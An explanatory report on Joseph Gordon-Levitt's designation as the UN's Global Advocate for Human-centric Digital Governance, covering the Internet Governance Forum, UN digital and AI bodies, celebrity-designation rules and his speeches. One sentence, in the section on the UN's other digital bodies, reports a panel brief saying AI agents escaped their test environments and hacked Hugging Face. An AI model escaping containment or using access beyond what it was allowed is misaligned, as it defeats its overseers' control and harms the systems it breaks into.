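# Joseph Gordon-Levitt as the UN's Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance

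## Which UN bodies deal with digital technology, and where does this role fit?

On 17 March 2026 the United Nations announced the American actor and filmmaker Joseph Gordon-Levitt as its first Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance. The role is unpaid, lasts two years and belongs to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's open yearly forum on internet policy.

Digital governance is the laws, standards, institutions and shared practices that steer the internet, online platforms and artificial intelligence (AI). Internet governance, an older and narrower term, covers the principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes that shape how the internet develops and how people use it. UN member states defined it in 2005 and reaffirmed that definition in December 2025 in Resolution 80/173, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of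 the General Assembly* (2025). Governments, companies and civil society groups, such as charities and campaign groups, all help make these rules and practices, so a technical standard agreed among engineers counts as governance just as a privacy law does.

The UN uses "human-centric" to describe policy that puts people's rights and interests ahead of technical or commercial aims. In paragraph 13 of the resolution, member states stressed the importance of a human-centric approach to digital technologies at every stage from design to use. The paragraph gives no test for whether a law or product is human-centric, and people with quite different policies can all claim the word. Gordon-Levitt explains the term by saying that "we need to complement profit incentives with human-centric incentives", as quoted in the UN's announcement (United Nations, 2026).

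A multistakeholder process brings governments, companies, civil society and technical experts into a discussion on an equal footing. In the usual multilateral UN process, states negotiate with one another while everyone else watches or lobbies. The distinction is less clear than these definitions suggest. The Internet Governance Forum's *UN Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance* promises all groups an "equal footing", but the member states' resolution refers to stakeholders acting "in their respective roles", which governments can read as reserving the decisions for themselves.

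### The Internet Governance Forum

The IGF came out of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in two parts, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The summit was meant to help countries work together on the opportunities and risks of information technology, according to Mishra's *At UN, nations pledge people-first digital future, tighter AI safeguards*. At Tunis, governments asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a forum where everyone with a stake in the internet could talk. They gave the forum a time limit, which they extended in 2010 and 2015, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*.

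The forum starts each year with an open call for topics. A Multistakeholder Advisory Group draws up the programme of the annual meeting, and outsiders propose the sessions. A secretariat inside the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) does the administrative work, and a Leadership Panel appointed by the Secretary-General promotes the results. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2026* reports more than 250 sessions, 9,000 participants and 165 countries, with separate programmes for members of parliament and for judges.

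Between meetings, smaller groups work on single subjects. National and regional initiatives (NRIs), which include youth forums, follow the forum's model locally. Member states counted more than 170 of them in the resolution. The NRIs also contribute to the global meeting. For example, organisers scheduled the fifteenth Africa IGF for early November 2026 in Accra, where participants would discuss the continent's priorities before contributing to the global process, according to Media Rights Agenda's *21st Internet Governance Forum Fixed for December 14 to 18 in Kenya*. The UN wants Gordon-Levitt to do much of his outreach through the NRIs.

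The forum doesn't produce treaties, votes or agreed declarations. Governments set it up in 2005 as a non-binding process with no oversight role. Its openness also makes it hard to negotiate a text, because participants would need to know who may block it, and there is no obvious way to decide that when a minister, a Meta lobbyist and a student can all speak. The forum's reports go to other UN bodies, and member states have asked those bodies to do no more than take the reports into account.

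Funding for the Internet Governance Forum's secretariat is precarious because donors can stop giving. According to the Forum's *IGF Trust Fund*, voluntary contributions pay for the secretariat's activities through a fund that UN DESA administers.

### What changed in December 2025

The General Assembly's twenty-year review of the summit, WSIS+20, had to decide whether the forum would continue. The review had begun badly. In April 2025, at a session of the UN commission that follows up on the summit, the United States called for a vote on a WSIS resolution that members had always passed by consensus, and lost 33 to 1. The Atlantic Council's *How the US retreat from the UN endangers the future* attributes the clash to references to climate, gender and the UN's development goals. The American delegation said at the same meeting that it wanted to protect the multistakeholder model.

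Negotiations remained difficult in the autumn. Afnic, which manages France's .fr internet domain, reports that there were objections to several dozen paragraphs and that a fourth draft was received no better, before the President of the General Assembly intervened. Member states adopted the text without a vote on 17 December 2025.

In paragraph 99 they made the IGF "a permanent forum of the United Nations". Its mandate no longer expires, so its supporters don't have to campaign for renewal every five or ten years. They kept its secretariat in UN DESA and asked for yearly reports on how it is improving its working methods. They also told it to work on a dialogue among governments that includes other stakeholders, but gave it no power to make rules.

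The General Assembly can give orders to the UN's own administration, which is why it could make a forum permanent. It can only make recommendations to governments about technology, so a state that ignores paragraph 13 of the resolution breaks no law.

Member states also left the forum's funding open. They called for "appropriate staffing and resources" and invited the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to propose a sustainable source of money during a session that ended in September 2026. The outcome is unclear. The request came at a bad time, as Guterres had warned of possible bankruptcy while presenting a 2026 budget with cuts of $577 million, or 15 per cent, according to the United Nations.

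### The UN's other digital bodies

UN DESA, the IGF's host, is a department of the UN's permanent administration. It gathers and analyses economic, social and environmental data and helps countries with development. Most of this work has little to do with the internet. UN DESA designated Gordon-Levitt as Global Advocate, but it has no authority over any government or company.

The Global Digital Compact is an agreement with no staff of its own. Member states adopted it in September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. They committed to connecting schools and hospitals, protecting children and rights online, and cooperating on AI, and they called on technology companies to assess the effects of their products and offer remedies for abuses. Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*, called it "the first universal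 agreement on AI governance". All member states could agree to it because it is not legally binding. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking the Global Digital Compact* (2026) contrasts it with the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject. It also reports civil society groups' complaints that successive drafts grew vaguer as diplomats looked for consensus, and that states negotiated the text almost alone although it is supposed to rest on the multistakeholder approach.

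The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies is responsible for following up the Compact. It coordinates the digital work of UN agencies but cannot bind anyone outside them. The UN therefore has two centres for digital policy, one around UN DESA and the IGF and one around this newer office. At the December 2025 review, Brazil asked for the two tracks to align so that they would not duplicate each other, according to Digital Watch's *Morning session* (2025).

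The newer side has two institutions for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts from different regions and disciplines, who assess the evidence on what AI does and might do. They presented a preliminary report on 6 July 2026 and warned that safeguards were failing to keep pace with the technology, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reported. The panel then published shorter briefs, including one in September that described how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel cannot compel anyone to act on its findings.

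The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political counterpart. Governments, companies, academics, civil society and technical experts attended its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, so it looks a lot like an IGF for AI. Like the IGF, it is a forum for discussion and does not legislate. The main argument for it is its reach. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The UN's telecommunications agency, its cultural agency UNESCO and its digital envoy share the secretariat, in which UN DESA has no part.

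The UN's announcement describes the Global Advocate as a public-facing complement to the IGF, the WSIS process and the Compact, and does not mention the panel or the Dialogue. The IGF discusses AI, and its December 2026 meeting in Nairobi has the theme "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence", but governments have built their dedicated AI institutions elsewhere in the UN. Gordon-Levitt talks about AI a great deal, but his title comes from the older part of the UN system that deals with the internet. Neither his role nor the IGF, which it serves, involves making policy. If he changes any rules, it will be through national parliaments or bodies like the European Union, which can pass binding law.

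### Guterres's call and the American refusal

AI has become one of the main subjects of UN diplomacy. Speakers raised it in 128 of 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate of September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The UN's news service, as carried by allAfrica, reported that he asked states to "begin discussions". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he urged them to develop the framework within a year and to put independent oversight in place. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements,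 outside evaluation of the most advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do these things alone. The next day he told the Security Council that the Dialogue gives every country a voice, that the panel gives them all the same evidence, and that states must use both to build cooperation (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

Guterres could only call on states to negotiate, because a Secretary-General cannot oblige them to. He leaves office at the end of December, eleven months before the deadline he set.

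The larger obstacle is the United States. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that his country totally rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). A day later his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That directly opposes the move Guterres has in mind from a forum for talks to a framework with oversight. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China, the other leading AI power, does not oppose international oversight within the UN. The United States does make narrow agreements, such as a deal with China on AI incidents that the Center on International Cooperation also describes.

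The United States is not the only country with reservations about the UN's role in governing AI. On 25 November, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft that would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, and the opponents included Japan, Canada, Norway and Switzerland. Their reasons varied. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that Canada called its objections mainly procedural, while the European Union complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before talks on it had begun. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how many states want AI rules, but it does suggest that expecting a common framework within a year is optimistic.

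### Does the US withdrawal reach the IGF?

On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the US government to withdraw from 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists UN DESA but not the IGF. For UN bodies, it defines withdrawal as ceasing to take part in them or fund them "to the extent permitted by law".

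The order cannot undo the forum's permanent mandate, which comes from a General Assembly resolution. The United States also remains a UN member and can still vote there, including on the forum's budget.

The order could hurt the IGF financially. UN News' *What the US withdrawal from UN bodies could mean* (2026) explains that the order would affect voluntary contributions, while funding from the UN's regular budget would continue. The IGF's secretariat has relied on voluntary contributions to a trust fund run by the department Trump named. On a plain reading of the order, American agencies may no longer pay into that fund, though other governments and private donors still can.

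Whether American officials can attend IGF meetings is less clear. The Secretary-General convenes the forum and UN DESA only services it, so an American diplomat could attend and argue that this is not participation in UN DESA. A more cautious official might not go. American companies, universities and campaigners are free to attend either way, because Trump addressed the order to federal agencies.

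In Digital Watch's *US exit from global bodies leaves digital governance mostly intact*, Jovan Kurbalija, a specialist in digital diplomacy, judged that the withdrawals leave digital governance largely intact because the United States stayed in the technical bodies that set standards and allocate radio spectrum. He made a partial exception for UN DESA and the UN's trade and development body, where he expects a loss of momentum, resources and influence over the agenda. That seems about right for the IGF, which will go on meeting, probably with less money and attention from the US government.

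Gordon-Levitt is a private citizen, so the order does not apply to him. But the UN announced his appointment ten weeks after Trump signed the order, and the US government has told its officials to leave the department that designated him.

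## What is the Global Advocate asked to do, and what is he not allowed to do?

The Global Advocate's job is publicity. According to the United Nations' press release of 17 March, *UN Appoints Joseph Gordon-Levitt as first Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance* (2026), he is meant to help the public understand how digital technology affects their daily lives, rights and opportunities. He is supposed to turn complicated policy debates into stories that people can follow.

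Li Junhua, the UN under-secretary-general who heads UN DESA, said the UN wanted an advocate because digital technologies are changing societies "often faster than our collective ability to respond". He said an advocate can connect global policy discussions with everyday experience. He did not say what should happen once people understand more.

Gordon-Levitt's statement in the release is more pointed than Li's and more political, because it deals with what drives companies rather than with public understanding. He said that conversations about digital technology are often "pretty money-centric", especially with so much capital going into AI, and that he found the IGF's community refreshing. He linked his call for human-centric incentives to the UN's Global Goals, the 17 Sustainable Development Goals that member states adopted in 2015. The UN published both statements together, so it knew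 from the start that its advocate had opinions about the AI industry.

### The terms

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) publishes the terms of the appointment on a question-and-answer page. The role is unpaid and lasts two years, from February 2026 to about February 2028. Gordon-Levitt is to speak in public, attend IGF and UN events, and take part in a minimum number of activities each year, though the page does not give the number.

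His outreach covers the NRIs and the IGF's smaller working groups. The press release emphasizes developing countries, where digital change is fast but uneven. A youth forum that wants him at its meeting has to ask the IGF secretariat, which coordinates his engagements.

He may raise money only where the UN authorises it, and he must follow the UN's rules. This could matter to the IGF's donor-funded secretariat, but neither the release nor the list of terms mentions any plan for him to raise money.

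The clearest restriction on the page is that the Global Advocate does not represent the UN or make policy, so when Gordon-Levitt says that a government should pass a law, he is not stating a UN position. The page also says that he supports UN priorities while respecting the organisation's impartiality and independence. It doesn't define impartiality or say whether this duty covers only his UN appearances or also what he says and writes at other times.

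Gordon-Levitt's term began before the public heard about it. The United Nations (2026) called him the first Global Advocate in a profile dated 24 February, three weeks before the press release. Anything he did in early March therefore fell within his term. The UN gave no reason for the gap, which may just be the time needed to prepare an announcement.

### Who designated him?

The UN's pages differ on who designated him. The press release names the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), as does a United Nations news item, which describes the IGF as part of UN DESA. The IGF's *Meet Our New Global Advocate!* names UN DESA. The IGF's list of terms names UN DESA in its introduction, but one of its answers says the IGF designated him.

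Under the UN's rules for celebrities, the head of the designating office guides the celebrity and can dismiss him, so it matters whether UN DESA or the IGF designated Gordon-Levitt. Li heads UN DESA. The IGF's head is less obvious, because it is a forum that the Secretary-General convenes, with a secretariat inside Li's department. Most likely, UN DESA made the designation on the IGF's behalf and Li could end it, though the UN doesn't say so on any of its pages.

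### The other titles

UN agencies have recruited celebrities as volunteers to publicise their work since 1954, when the children's fund UNICEF started the first goodwill ambassador programme. The refugee agency followed in the early 1980s. In 1997 Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, created the Messengers of Peace, whom he chose himself. On its page, the IGF dates "this programme" to 1997, so it apparently treats the Global Advocate role as a descendant of the Messengers.

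Messenger of Peace is the highest honour that a Secretary-General gives to a global citizen, according to the United Nations' *How do Messengers of Peace contribute*. The United Nations says there are currently 13 Messengers, each with a special subject. The heads of agencies choose goodwill ambassadors, and the Secretary-General then endorses them.

The Secretary-General appoints a mixed group of Sustainable Development Goals Advocates to promote the goals. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints New Sustainable Development Goals Advocates* announced one class of 17. The chef Massimo Bottura and the entertainer Lilly Singh were among four people who joined in September 2024, allAfrica reported. Pedro Sánchez, the prime minister of Spain, joined Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, as co-chair, according to the Curaçao Chronicle. Nobody expects a serving prime minister to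 stay out of politics, so the UN evidently doesn't hold everyone who speaks for its causes to the same standard of impartiality.

"Global Advocate" is a newer title, and Gordon-Levitt is not the first to hold it. The IGF calls his role the first of its kind, which is true only of its subject. In April 2015, the United Nations announced that the Secretary-General had appointed the actor Daniel Craig to a three-year term as Global Advocate for eliminating mines and other explosive hazards. The photographer Giles Duley, who had been severely injured by an improvised bomb in Afghanistan, became Global Advocate for people with disabilities in conflict in December 2022, according to the United Nations' *Giles Duley*. He served until December 2025, and Global Issues' *‘The system has failed’* (2025) reports that on his last day he said he felt he had failed in his core mission. In July 2025, UN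 Peacekeeping announced the Nigerian poet Maryam Bukar Hassan as Global Advocate for Peace.

| Title | Who appoints | Term | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger of Peace | The Secretary-General | Two years, renewable | UN guidelines of 2003 and 2009 |
| Goodwill ambassador | The head of a UN agency, with the Secretary-General's endorsement | Two years, renewable, normally up to six in total | The same guidelines, plus the agency's own rules |
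| Sustainable Development Goals Advocate | The Secretary-General | Can last several years: Mottley has served since 2022 | The guidelines do not mention this title |
| Global Advocate (Craig and Duley) | The Secretary-General | Three years | The guidelines do not mention this title |
| Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance | UN DESA or the IGF | Two years from February 2026 | The IGF's published terms; the guidelines may also apply |

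### What the UN's guidelines say

For almost fifty years each agency managed its celebrities as it liked. Annan issued the first common rules, the United Nations' *Guidelines for the Designation of Goodwill Ambassadors and Messengers of Peace*, in April 2003. They require the head of an agency to tell the Secretary-General at least four weeks before announcing a new ambassador, explain the choice, and confirm that someone has checked the person's suitability. Ambassadors are not UN staff and get no salary, though the UN may pay them a symbolic dollar a year and may cover their travel on its behalf.

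Three years later the Joint Inspection Unit, which evaluates bodies across the UN system, examined how this was working. Its inspectors sent questionnaires to 27 organisations and interviewed officials at 14 for *Goodwill Ambassadors in the United Nations System* (Fall and Tang, 2006). They counted more than 400 celebrities under some 15 titles, including "Champions of Health", "Youth Emissaries" and "Ambassadors against Hunger". UNICEF alone had 234. At three organisations with long lists of international ambassadors, the inspectors found only a handful who were genuinely involved.

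Fall and Tang thought so many titles confused the public and the press. They found that at least one organisation had invented a title to avoid giving the Secretary-General four weeks' notice. They recommended that the UN use "Goodwill Ambassador" for nearly everyone, limit service to ten years, and evaluate each person's work before renewing a term.

The UN revised its guidelines in September 2009, and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) reprints them in its own rules. The revision partly meets the inspectors' requests. Agencies and partnerships may designate goodwill ambassadors, but "No other title shall be used". Ambassadors can normally serve no more than three terms in a row, or six years. They are each asked to do at least three activities or events a year, which may be the minimum that the IGF's page does not state.

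**Conduct.** Both versions expect celebrities to respect the UN's impartiality and independence, and to avoid conduct that would reflect badly on it. Celebrities must also avoid any activity incompatible with the UN's purposes and principles, use good judgement, and get guidance on their activities from the office that designated them. The duty to use good judgement is limited to their work for the UN, but the duties about impartiality and incompatible activities are not, so on a plain reading they also apply outside that work.

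**Political statements.** The guidelines have no separate rule about supporting a bill or criticising a government. They describe public advocacy as part of the role, so impartiality can't mean having no views. Individual agencies' rules can be more specific. UNODC's include sample terms for the actor Christopher Kennedy Lawford, who was to speak about treatment for drug dependence. Any policy statement he made had to be in line with UN policy "as determined by its Member States". That clause would be awkward for an advocate on AI, because member states have agreed on broad principles but on few particular laws. It is unclear whether Gordon-Levitt signed a similar clause.

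The UN's population fund, UNFPA, takes a different approach. It tells its offices to brief celebrities on sensitive subjects to avoid while representing the fund, and to give them agreed talking points where possible (UNFPA, 2021). It also asks celebrities to engage with governments and policymakers on its issues, so it wants them to do some lobbying. UNFPA does not appoint people who hold public or political office, or their spouses or close relatives. Fall and Tang (2006) had recommended something similar, because active politicians may have interests of their own.

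The UN-wide guidelines contain little about business interests. They require "integrity" and a suitability check, but they don't require ambassadors to declare their investments or give up paid work. The agencies' own rules add some detail. UNFPA's offices must look into a candidate's commercial interests, political behaviour and press coverage, concentrating on the past five years, and complete a separate form for each company or organisation the person is associated with. Someone must also monitor the celebrity's public activities after the appointment.

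A draft memo in UNODC's rules gives an idea of what such a check finds. In 2013, UNODC officials proposed the Colombian footballer Radamel Falcao and told their director what he earned, which Russian businessman owned most of his club, and how he had met his wife. They also expected Falcao to pay for his own travel.

Such a check on Gordon-Levitt would have found a relevant interest. The UN's profile of him mentions HITRECORD, the online community for creative collaboration that he co-founded, a thriller about AI that he is due to direct, and his articles calling for payment to people whose work trains AI models. He works in an industry that would benefit from such payments. That is no sign of bad faith, and the UN apparently saw his background as a qualification. But UNFPA's forms are meant to record this sort of interest, and the UN has not said whether anyone filled in an equivalent form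 for him.

The head of the designating office must end an appointment if, in his or her view, the celebrity cannot or will not do the job, or has done something incompatible with the role or with the UN's principles. The head must also end it if doing so would be in the UN's interest, which leaves him or her a lot of discretion. The guidelines set no notice period and provide no appeal.

Fall and Tang found that officials had rarely used this power and that most terms were simply renewed when they ended. They accepted that dropping a celebrity is delicate for any organisation. UNFPA requires its offices to write a plan for the press and diplomatic consequences before they dismiss anyone. If UN DESA became unhappy with Gordon-Levitt, it would probably find it easier to let his term run out.

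### Do these rules bind Gordon-Levitt?

No published document says that they do, and there is decent evidence on both sides.

The wording of his terms suggests that the guidelines apply to him. The first answer on the IGF's page, about the UN's tradition of enlisting prominent volunteers, comes almost directly from them. The conditions on fundraising, the minimum number of activities and the phrase about impartiality and independence all have close equivalents in the 2009 version. Whoever wrote the page almost certainly worked from the guidelines or something based on them. The guidelines also apply to the UN Secretariat, the organisation's central administration, which includes UN DESA.

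But if the guidelines apply in full, the appointment seems to break them. The 2003 version lists 11 bodies that may designate goodwill ambassadors and forbids the rest to do so. UNFPA's 2021 policy lists 15, but UN DESA is on neither list. "Global Advocate" is also the kind of additional title that the 2009 version rules out.

The UN seems to have solved this by treating advocates as a separate category. According to its website, they serve particular campaigns and initiatives for a limited time, and either the Secretary-General or the heads of other UN bodies may designate them. Other offices have done much the same. In October 2025 the UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs, which is also missing from both lists, made the physicist Brian Cox "UN Champion for Space", according to the United Nations. So UN DESA was following an established practice, and there is no evidence that it picked the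 title to avoid giving notice. The UN may also have revised its guidelines again since 2009 to allow for this.

At UNFPA, people titled "Advocate" or "Champion" sign a shorter contract than ambassadors do, and they don't need approval from UNFPA's executive director or the Secretary-General. UNFPA still vets them and can dismiss them immediately for activity incompatible with the UN's principles. If UN DESA works similarly, Gordon-Levitt has the same basic duties as a goodwill ambassador, with less paperwork.

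The short list on the IGF's page, which includes impartiality, certainly applies to him. A later section covers whether his campaigns for particular laws fit that duty. The answer depends partly on documents that only he and the UN have seen.

### What the UN has not published

Under the guidelines, every ambassador gets a letter of designation with terms of reference that set out the duties. Gordon-Levitt's letter, if he has one, is the most useful missing document because it would show who designated him, which rules he accepted and whether he needs clearance before he talks about legislation.

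The UN has not explained how it chose him either. The press release says that he had contributed to the IGF since its June 2025 meeting in Norway and addressed the General Assembly that December. This fits UNFPA's advice to work with a celebrity informally before offering a title. But the release doesn't say who proposed him, whether the UN considered anyone else, or whether Guterres approved the choice.

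An unpaid advocate still costs money for travel and staff time, but there is no published budget, and the IGF doesn't say on its pages who pays. The sums are probably small. In 2006 UNICEF, which had by far the most ambassadors, had a two-year budget of $350,000 for its programme, not counting staff, and the Food and Agriculture Organization had $34,500. Fall and Tang noted that some celebrities paid for all their own travel. For a secretariat that relies on donations, even a few long-haul trips to regional forums would be a noticeable expense.

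The UN also hasn't published targets or a measure of success, though its agencies know how to write them. The sample work plan for Lawford divides a year into quarters, gives each activity an "impact indicator" and includes a column for the cost. Most of the indicators are press coverage and money raised, which are easy to count but show little about whether anyone learned anything. Officials told Fall and Tang that the results of advocacy are hard to measure, and the inspectors suggested measures to try, from audience numbers and donations to changes in behaviour.

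The inspectors' list also included "impact on legislation", so they evidently saw nothing improper in a UN celebrity helping to change a law, at least on subjects where the UN had a clear position.

The stated aim of Gordon-Levitt's role is public understanding, so the natural test would be to survey people before and after they encounter his work. The UN has announced no such survey. Under the 2009 guidelines, a short yearly report on ambassadors' activities should go to the UN's communications department. If UN DESA follows them, it should write a report on his first year in early 2027, though it would not have to publish it.

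## How did an actor come to the role, and what has he done in it?

Gordon-Levitt is best known for the television comedy *3rd Rock from the Sun* and for films such as *Inception*. He also founded the internet company HITRECORD with his brother Dan in 2005, according to Martin Cid Magazine. It is an open production company where anyone can contribute creative work and other members can rework it and add to it. Some finished projects make money. HITRECORD keeps half of the profit and shares the other half among the project's contributors, including Gordon-Levitt if he was one of them. The company has won two Emmy awards for interactive programmes.

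He now wants a similar arrangement with AI companies, in which they pay the people whose work trains their models. He argued for this in a Washington Post article before he had any connection with the UN. He also spoke at Taiwan's Plurality Summit in support of Audrey Tang, the programmer who became the country's digital minister and used online tools to consult citizens about policy. The Internet Governance Forum's speaker biography, *Mr. Joseph Gordon-Levitt*, mentions both.

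Several of his roles have involved technology. In *Don Jon*, which he also wrote and directed, he played a man addicted to online pornography. In *Snowden*, he played Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about American surveillance, and in the series *Super Pumped*, he played Travis Kalanick, the former chief executive of Uber. The United Nations credited him with a "sustained interest" in what digital technology does to society. These roles do not make him an expert on surveillance or labour law, and the United Nations did not claim that they did.

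His next project is the thriller about AI. In December, Fortune's *The Artist and the Algorithm* (2025) described him as directing it for Netflix. Two months later, the United Nations (2026) wrote that he was due to direct it for the production company of the filmmakers Rian Johnson and Ram Bergman, so his work on it was probably at an early stage when his term began.

### Lillestrøm, June 2025

The IGF held its twentieth annual meeting in Lillestrøm, near Oslo, from 23 to 27 June 2025. Gordon-Levitt spoke at the opening ceremony, as did the prime minister of Norway, the president of Mauritius and an executive vice-president of the European Commission. According to Digital Watch's *Opening Ceremony*, he argued for stronger governance of AI and said that people should own their digital data. He has made the same case for what he calls the "digital self" at Web Summit, a technology conference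 in Lisbon, in a conversation he published in his online journal.

On 24 June the Internet Governance Forum (2025) also gave him his own half-hour session in the plenary hall, moderated by Chinasa T. Okolo, a researcher on AI policy. The subject was how generative AI is affecting artists and film-making. According to the United Nations' *Fireside Chat with Joseph Gordon-Levitt* (2025), the organisers planned to cover who owns creative content, how governments might regulate AI, and what would protect artists in different countries.

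Film-makers seldom attend the IGF, which seems to have been part of Gordon-Levitt's appeal. When the United Nations announced his appointment, it said he had brought "a rare film industry perspective" to the forum in Norway, particularly on pay and automation. At that point he was mostly speaking for people in his own industry.

### The General Assembly, 17 December 2025

Six months later he spoke on a broader subject at the General Assembly's WSIS+20 review, where companies and civil society groups followed the governments and UN agencies. Gordon-Levitt had no UN title yet, and the speakers' list listed him under HITRECORD. Meta, Microsoft and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, spoke at the same meeting.

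The United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025) is a speech-recognition transcript that the UN does not treat as an official record. Gordon-Levitt's part is about 560 words, which takes around four minutes to say at an ordinary pace. The Assembly's president had asked individual delegations to speak for no more than three minutes.

He began by thanking Kenya and Albania, which had led the negotiations, and UN DESA, the department that would designate him two months later. He said that social media in its early years gave everyone a voice and helped people who wanted connection find a community. But "market pressures set in", he said, and "what had been about connection became more about addiction", as companies designed their feed algorithms to hold people's attention and bring in advertising money. He blamed these algorithms for a global crisis of mental health and loneliness, especially among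 the young, and for a rise in extremism, polarization and authoritarianism. He said that people in developing countries often suffered the worst effects.

He asked the delegates whether they would learn from these mistakes now that AI had arrived. He said that AI could do a lot of good, as social media could, but that the biggest AI companies were running "the same engagement maximizing algorithms" with the same advertising business models. If market forces alone guided AI, he said, the world should expect the same damage.

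"Governments need to get in the game," he told them. For twenty years, he said, they had mostly kept their hands off digital technology while businesses ran an experiment on billions of people. He thought this was changing. He had just met an Australian official, and he praised Australia's new social media law as an example that more and more countries were following. He ended by telling the civil servants in the hall, who he said serve everybody and not just a bottom line, that it was their time to step up and work with industry. He thanked them as a father of three, a citizen of a democracy and a human being.

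This argument by analogy assumes that feeds designed to sell advertising caused the harms he listed, and that AI companies have the same incentives. He offered no evidence for either claim in the speech. His description of governments fits the United States better than Europe. The European Union has enforced a general privacy law since 2018, and its Digital Services Act, which imposes duties on large platforms, has applied in full since early 2024. The Australian law is also an awkward example. It took effect a week before he spoke and requires platforms to stop children under 16 from holding accounts, but it does little about the "predatory algorithms" from which he said it protected young people.

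His speech was about regulation. He did not mention paying artists, although he was there on behalf of a company that does so. He also did not mention the IGF, which cannot regulate anyone, although several earlier speakers had praised it and member states were about to make it permanent.

Microsoft's representative had asked shortly before for a "predictable policy landscape that enables innovation and investment", and Gordon-Levitt was blunt by comparison. The founder of Cibervoluntarios, a Spanish foundation that helps people understand technology, had also criticized the industry, warning that technological power was becoming concentrated in very few hands.

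Many of the governments had come to talk about unequal access to technology, and Thailand, Colombia and Cuba all complained about it. The UN's trade and development body reported that only a third of people in low-income countries are online, according to Digital Watch. The Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network that spoke just before Gordon-Levitt, objected that the usual figures for internet use count anyone who has gone online once in three months. That puts a farmer who buys a little data a few times a year in the same category as someone on Wall Street who is always online. Gordon-Levitt talked about harm to people who already use the internet a lot and did not mention people who can hardly use it at all. That omission matters more now that the UN has given him a job with a particular emphasis on developing countries.

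The speech could not have changed the resolution, because negotiators had already finished the text, which member states adopted that afternoon. But the audience seems to have liked the speech. The next speaker, from the campaign group Global Partners Digital, opened with "What an act to follow". The UN's news service interviewed Gordon-Levitt on the sidelines, and Mishra quotes him as saying that the people he had met there inspired him because they were working "not just for a dollar", in what he called "a bit of a David and Goliath dynamic".

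### His work for the UN since March 2026

The UN has published little about what he has done as Global Advocate. His earliest contribution to a UN meeting that the UN has documented is a video of two minutes and 42 seconds for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. In it he called for AI policies that are "effective, enforceable and fair", according to the United Nations' *Message by Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance* (2026).

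"Enforceable" is the most pointed of those words, because the Dialogue, like the IGF, only holds discussions. He was in effect asking governments to legislate, as he had at the General Assembly. He was also working outside the part of the UN that designated him, so the UN apparently sees him as useful for AI in general as well as for the IGF.

His next known engagement was in New York on Monday 21 September, the day before leaders began their annual speeches to the General Assembly. The UN holds interviews and panels for the press that week, called the SDG Media Zone after the Sustainable Development Goals. According to the advance programme, the United Nations' *SDG Media Zone*, he was to talk for 15 minutes about children and AI, including toys, chatbots and AI companions. The organisers wanted him to discuss what companies, governments and families should each do, and how AI could help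 children learn without exploiting their attention or trust.

An advance programme is evidence of what the UN wanted from him, not of what he said. The chosen topic, protecting children, is probably the one of his subjects that member states disagree about least, so it is comfortable for an advocate who must respect the UN's impartiality. He had moved some way from film-makers' pay, his main subject in Norway.

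The third engagement is harder to identify. On 10 October, The A.V. Club's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt, in his new U.N.-appointed role, addresses AI impact* reported on a video interview for which The New York Times had asked him to film his answers on his phone "before addressing world leaders" about AI. The A.V. Club did not name the meeting or report what he told the leaders. Ray (2026), in *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Sounds the Alarm on AI Models*, wrote only that he was on his way to the UN.

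He may have filmed the answers on 21 September, since the dates are close enough and leaders were arriving in New York that week. But the session in the SDG Media Zone was a conversation with the media, not an address to world leaders, and he could equally have spoken at a separate event on another day. Without the name of the meeting or a text of his remarks, we can say only that he went to UN headquarters in the early autumn and apparently spoke there about AI.

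If the address and the media session were separate, he had made three contributions by early December. That would match the yearly minimum in the UN's guidelines for goodwill ambassadors, if that minimum applies to him.

### The New York Times interview

The interview is the best example so far of Gordon-Levitt doing the job the UN described. A newspaper arranged it, so it is not strictly UN work, but he appeared as the UN's advocate.

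The Times first asked Gordon-Levitt why anyone should listen to an actor. "Very fair question," he replied, according to The A.V. Club. "Don't listen to an actor." He told viewers to read *Human Compatible* by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, to look up Yoshua Bengio, a machine learning pioneer who now works on AI safety, and to read writing by people in alignment, safety and policy. He said he had read it all, and that listening to him was "a shortcut" for anyone who didn't want to.

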